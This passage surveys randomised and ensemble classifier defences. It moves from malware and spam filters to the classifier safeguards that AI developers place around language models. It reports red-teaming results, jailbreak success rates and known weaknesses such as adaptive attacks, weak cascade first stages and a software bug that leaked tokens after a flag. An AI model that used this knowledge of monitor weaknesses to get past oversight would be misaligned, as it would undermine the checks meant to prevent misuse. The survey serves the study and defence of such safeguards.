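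The 2026 paper also describes later work that treats the choice of switching probabilities as a game in which the defender commits first and has to plan for both ordinary malware and malware that tries to evade detection. The optimised switching reportedly caught more than 45% of the malware that the original random switching had missed, and more than 30% of the evasive malware it had missed. If the original had missed 20% of evasive malware, for example, the new version would still miss up to 14%.

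*Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) makes a single detector random by running its circuits at too low a voltage, which causes occasional calculation errors. Its theoretical argument divides the error in the attacker's copy into a part that shrinks as she collects more answers and a part that depends on how well her kind of model can fit the detector. The second part can be zero if the detector is fixed. But no fixed copy can exactly match a detector that answers randomly, so some error remains however many queries she makes. She can still learn which programs nearly always pass.

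### Trying the same input again

An attacker facing a fresh draw may not need to learn anything. If each try succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table compares this with a filter that the defender chose once by coin toss and kept secret:

| Tries with the same message | Fresh draw, 50% each | Fresh draw, 10% each | Fixed secret, 50% |
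|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65.1% | 50% |

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, called the advantage attackers gain from repeated attempts the "Nag Factor". It matters when queries take few resources and carry little risk, and one success is valuable. These conditions fit an intruder who needs to get one malicious file past a scanner better than a spammer who needs thousands of deliveries, or malware that the operator deletes the first time a detector flags it.

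Lucas and colleagues tested repeated attacks on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the same network and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise patterns for every image. On CIFAR-10, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. Suppose a random defence classifies each of a group of images correctly 90% of the time. After ten attempts, only 35% of the images will have been classified correctly every time, whereas fixed noise would protect about 90% of them however often the attacker tried.

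The attacker had full knowledge of both the random and fixed versions. With five or more noisy copies, the two were about equally hard to fool, so the protection came from the vote rather than the randomness. A second defence gave nearly identical results in its random and fixed forms.

The third, DiffPure, is less clear-cut. It adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. Fixing the pattern therefore caused a substantial loss of 21 percentage points, although Lucas and colleagues emphasised that most of the protection remained. Cycling through three patterns recovered the entire loss, which suggests that changing the noise made the attack less effective. An attacker who targeted all three patterns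 together might have done better.

The fixed secret has the opposite weakness, because an attacker who varies her messages learns from every answer. In the 2008 SpamAssassin experiment, the filter used one of 100 sets of weights. A spammer who knows all 100 can identify the one in use with seven answers, if she can find messages that half of the remaining sets would classify differently from the other half.

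A designer could instead use a secret function of the message to select which member classifies it. Identical copies would then always get the same answer. But the function would have to ignore trivial edits, or the spammer could trigger a new selection by adding a space.

### A hidden random code

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) tried to build a fixed secret that leaks very little. Their ensemble classifies images into several classes, but each member answers only a yes-or-no question. For each member, the designer randomly divides the classes into two groups, so one member might separate dogs, ships and frogs from everything else. Each class has a code that records which group it belongs to in each division. The system compares the members' answers for an image with these codes and outputs the class with the closest one,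 or abstains if even that code differs from the answers in too many places.

Suppose an ensemble has 500 members and assigns a label only if fewer than 50 of their answers differ from that class's code, abstaining otherwise. About 250 members put dogs and cats in different groups. To make the system label a dog as a cat, an attacker has to flip more than 200 of those members' answers while leaving nearly all the others unchanged. She sees only the final label and does not know which members separate dogs from cats.

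The protection depends on how often a change to the image fails to flip a member that separates the two classes. Call this failure rate δ, the number of members M and the permitted share of differences r. If r is below δ/2, the probability of reaching one chosen wrong class is at most

exp(−2M × (δ/2 − r)²)

With δ at 0.4 and r at 0.1, this is about 14% for 100 members and 0.005% for 500. The designer cannot make r too small, because the members' ordinary mistakes would then make the system abstain on many legitimate images.

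The security proof works by reduction. Shi and colleagues showed that an attacker who could beat the whole ensemble with a limited number of queries could also, with high probability, flip a single random member's output without querying that member, a task they assumed to be hard. The reduction works because one member's output rarely decides the final label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the labels about any particular member's groups.

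The proof covers only one round of queries, all chosen in advance. An adaptive attacker can use earlier answers to alter an image until one member decides its label, and then learn about that member. Shi and colleagues excluded such attacks, which they said take 10,000 or more adaptive queries. They did test ten rounds of queries, and the ensemble resisted the attack well when r was small. But the attacker in that test trained a simple two-layer network as a substitute and used a one-step gradient attack on it. The accuracy figures also count every abstention on an attacked image as a success for the defender.

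The hardness assumption has no proof either. In tests on CIFAR-10, it held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable to changes that made the networks classify them as frogs. The networks seemed to learn what a frog looks like regardless of which classes were grouped with it.

The basic construction offers no benefit for malware or spam detection. With only two classes, every useful member has to separate malicious from legitimate inputs, so there are no other classes to shuffle. Members trained in the same way on the same data would be the same classifier, apart from which class they label positive.

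### Members that monitor without voting

As a defence, the 2018 study that tested repeated probes trains the voting members on a random half of the features and keeps the rest for hidden members, which monitor every input but do not vote. The hidden members never affect the ensemble's answer, so an attacker who learns to satisfy the voting members cannot use queries to find out what the hidden ones would accept.

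The researchers simulated an attacker who trained her own ensemble on the detector's answers and used only probes on which its members strongly agreed:

| Data | Training accuracy, all features | Training accuracy, half the features | Attacks that evade the voting members | Attacks that would evade the hidden members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
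| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

The design gives the defender a way to notice successful attacks afterwards and features for retraining, but it does not prevent evasion, since 99% of attacks still got through. On phishing pages, 56% of successful attacks split the vote of a separate monitoring ensemble, compared with 19% when the detector used all the features. On mouse movements, the share rose only from 0.2% to 7.5%. These figures cover only attacks, so they do not show how many legitimate inputs would also split the vote.

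The study also reports a drawback of detectors that enclose the legitimate data very tightly. On the artificial data, a one-class detector let through only 4% of attacks, compared with 99% for a two-class detector. But none of the attacks that evaded the one-class detector split the monitoring ensemble's vote, because the detector's answers had led the attacker to inputs that resembled legitimate ones. Many designers would still accept this drawback for such a large reduction in evasion.

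The system's responses must also not reveal the output of a hidden monitor. If the system blocks an input as soon as the monitor flags it, the monitor's output affects a decision the attacker can observe, so the attacker can query it like any other member of the ensemble. The defender has to let some attacks through or delay the response long enough that the attacker cannot tell which input caused it.

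### Whether a secret ensemble counts as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography, is that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Designers of modern ciphers follow it by publishing the method and hiding only a key, which users can replace if it leaks. According to the 2018 study, hiding the importance of features is compatible with the principle, because the attacker may know every feature the system collects and lacks only the knowledge of which ones determine its decisions.

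A secret ensemble can meet the principle in a similar way if the designer publishes the training method and the data, keeps the random choices secret, and trains a new ensemble after a leak. The number of possible choices can be very large. For example, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ ways to choose half of SpamAssassin's 549 tests for just one member.

But this number is a poor measure of security. A cipher key with one wrong digit is useless, whereas an attack built on one ensemble often works on another trained on the same data. When Smutz and Stavrou's support vector machines shared all their features, attacks built on a single machine also fooled the ensemble, so retraining on new random examples would have done little to stop such attacks.

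A designer can test this by giving a simulated attacker one complete ensemble, letting her build the best attacks she can, and trying them on ensembles made with new random choices. If most still work, the secrecy provides very little protection, and replacing the ensemble will not restore it. If few work, the protection depends on how quickly the attacker can learn the new ensemble. At Lowd and Meek's median of 10,000 queries, a spammer who can send 100 test messages a day from each account needs 100 days with one account but only a day with 100 accounts. Replacing the ensemble every week would therefore stop a spammer with one account but barely hinder one with 100.

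## Combined classifiers as safeguards for language models

A large language model is a program that answers written requests, called prompts. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past this training. Since 2025, several developers have described placing ensembles of classifiers around their models as a further barrier. The AI company Anthropic has published the most measurements.

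### Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the prompt and another on the model's answer. Both are language models fine-tuned on artificial examples. To make these examples, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate harmful and harmless prompts and answers from it.

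Either classifier can block an exchange, so the system combines them with an OR rule. The output classifier also applies an OR rule within each answer. It calculates a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer as soon as one score passes the threshold, so a long answer has more chances to cause a false alarm. The researchers chose the two thresholds together, looking for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system's false alarms below fixed limits.

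They tested the members on a sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system at the developer's request. Without classifiers, 14% of the prompts got a harmful answer with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The input classifier alone reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful cases that passed the input classifier. To tell whether the two fail independently, one would also need the output classifier's miss rate on its own.

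The paper's main results come from two versions of this system. About 183 active red-teamers attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased compute by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, rather than against human attackers.

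### One classifier for the whole exchange

Some harmful answers look harmless without the prompt, so a pair of classifiers that judge the prompt and the answer separately can miss them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which receives the prompt together with the answer so far. In the terms used for spam filters, this was a change from an ensemble to a monolithic classifier.

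The system used the existing input classifier, without special training, to check the whole exchange. Red-teamers found fewer serious attacks per query against it than against the older pair of classifiers, but it used 50% more computing because a larger model had to check every answer.

### Cascades and the AND rule

To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and a larger one judges only those the first flags. The system refuses only if both flag the exchange, which is an AND rule. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses 6.9%, more than either stage alone.

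The first stage therefore has to flag generously, which is acceptable because a false alarm there uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming, and it escalated about 10% of ordinary traffic. The first classifier needs about a third as much compute per run as the second but runs on everything, so it accounted for 77% of the total compute. The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system. More than half of that reduction came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which alone cut the compute needed for classification to a third.

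A weak first stage can sometimes improve accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their strongest classifier alone. They thought this was because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed many of the second's false alarms but few of its correct detections. But they measured this on a fixed set of prompts, and warned that an attacker who can reliably get past the weak classifier never reaches the strong one.

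### Probes and weighted sums

While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies these by weights and adds up the results, as SpamAssassin does with its tests. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

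Their final system uses a probe as the first stage and combines its score with that of a larger classifier in the second:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose, with made-up thresholds, that the system escalates an exchange to the classifier if the probe's score is above −2, and refuses it if the final score, a weighted sum of the two scores, is above 0. This is an AND rule, because the system refuses only if both thresholds are exceeded. If the probe gives −1 and the classifier 3, the final score is 0.8 and the system refuses. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.15, so the classifier has prevented a false alarm. If the probe gives −3, the exchange goes through without reaching the classifier, even if the classifier would have given it 10.

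Adding logits also has the same weakness as the product rule, because a logit has no lower limit. If the classifier's logit for a harmful exchange were −10, the probe's logit would have to exceed 8.2 for the system to refuse it.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's researchers compared all four systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table sets the computing cost of the older pair at 100:

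| System | Fusion rule | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | OR | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | None | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | AND | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then blended score | AND with a weighted sum | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

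The last system saves a lot of computing because, in ordinary use, it escalated only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, or 55,000 of every million exchanges. It would refuse 500 of that million. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard its Claude Opus 4.0 model would add roughly 1% to the computing required.

The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the red-teamers found so few attacks. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break per query, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 attacks found against them would be against the exchange classifier. The same calculation for the older pair and the last system gives about 15%. The comparison is also uneven, since the systems guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions for the last two systems.

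No red-teamer in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got all eight questions answered. Experts working outside the programme did find such attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The last system also withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of work in its programme, but the cascade's history shows how much such a result depends on who is attacking.

Anthropic describes the last system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% that the researchers measured for their newer version of the same design, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

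### A cascade with two thresholds

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested that a first stage could sort inputs into harmless, harmful and uncertain, and pass on only the uncertain ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a design of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. Their system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and has a language model decide if the score is in between.

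The system combines OR and AND. It blocks a prompt if the probe scores it very high, or if the probe is unsure and the language model flags it. A mistake by the language model therefore cannot release a prompt that the probe scored very high, whereas in Anthropic's design the second classifier can overrule the probe.

The researchers measured performance with a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on unrelated traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe alone had an error rate of 2.64%, and the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had one of 2.04%. A cascade that passed 8% of prompts to the language model had a lower error rate than either, although the uncertainty was large. The researchers reported that a cascade could outperform Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

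A probe also needs a fusion rule of its own, because it has to turn the scores of many tokens into one. This matters most for very long prompts, in which the harmful request may be a tiny part of the text. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing it:

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
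| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the evidence, while taking the maximum acts like an OR rule, in which any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens can trigger a detection. Averaging over short stretches before taking the maximum largely avoids both problems. Anthropic's probe similarly smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not stop an answer.

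The work informed Google's use of probes in its Gemini products, but the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Of one set of automatically generated attacks, the probe in the cascade missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for a model that, by the company's assessment, can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. The model refuses harmful requests. Separate classifiers, some of which use activations, check for misuse, and OpenAI also looks for it afterwards. Another set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears to exceed what the user authorised.

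The description does not state a fusion rule. If the model's refusals and each group of classifiers can stop a request independently, they are combined by an OR rule, whatever rules operate inside each group. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, but this measures only the model's refusals and not the combined system. The company warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work but does not say how often.

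OpenAI has also used a cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote its description of a GPT-5 system whose first stage only checks whether the content concerns biology. By design, such a filter escalates harmless content, such as a student's biology homework, along with dangerous requests.

### Whether these members are diverse

Anthropic built its classifiers on related language models and trained them on synthetic examples from the same source. The probe used part of the same training set, labeled by another classifier of the same kind. If the constitution leaves out some kind of harmful content, all of them could easily miss it.

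There is some evidence that the probe and the larger classifier still make different errors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by harmfulness. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers of different sizes did. Blending the probe with the larger classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while blending the two separate classifiers helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which normally makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

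Google's results support the same conclusion. Its probe uses the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also served as a judge in the cascade. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%, but on the automatically generated attacks, the probe missed twice as many as Flash. Classifiers built on the same model can therefore have quite different weaknesses, though these rates do not measure how often both fail on the same prompt.

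This evidence is better than agreement on ordinary traffic because the inputs were attacks, but nobody designed those attacks to defeat the combined members. All the members also process the same text, so an attacker who changes one sentence changes every member's input. The guarantees for spam filters with separate feature sets therefore do not apply.

Anthropic's publications differ on how well a probe would withstand direct attack. In its summary of the 2026 system, the company says that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier cautioned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers, partly because they belong to the model under attack. The later red-teaming is somewhat reassuring, since every exchange had to pass the probe and testers found only one high-risk attack. However, it tested the probe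 and the classifier together, not the probe alone.

The member classifiers also depend on the software that connects them. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report seemed to contain a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.
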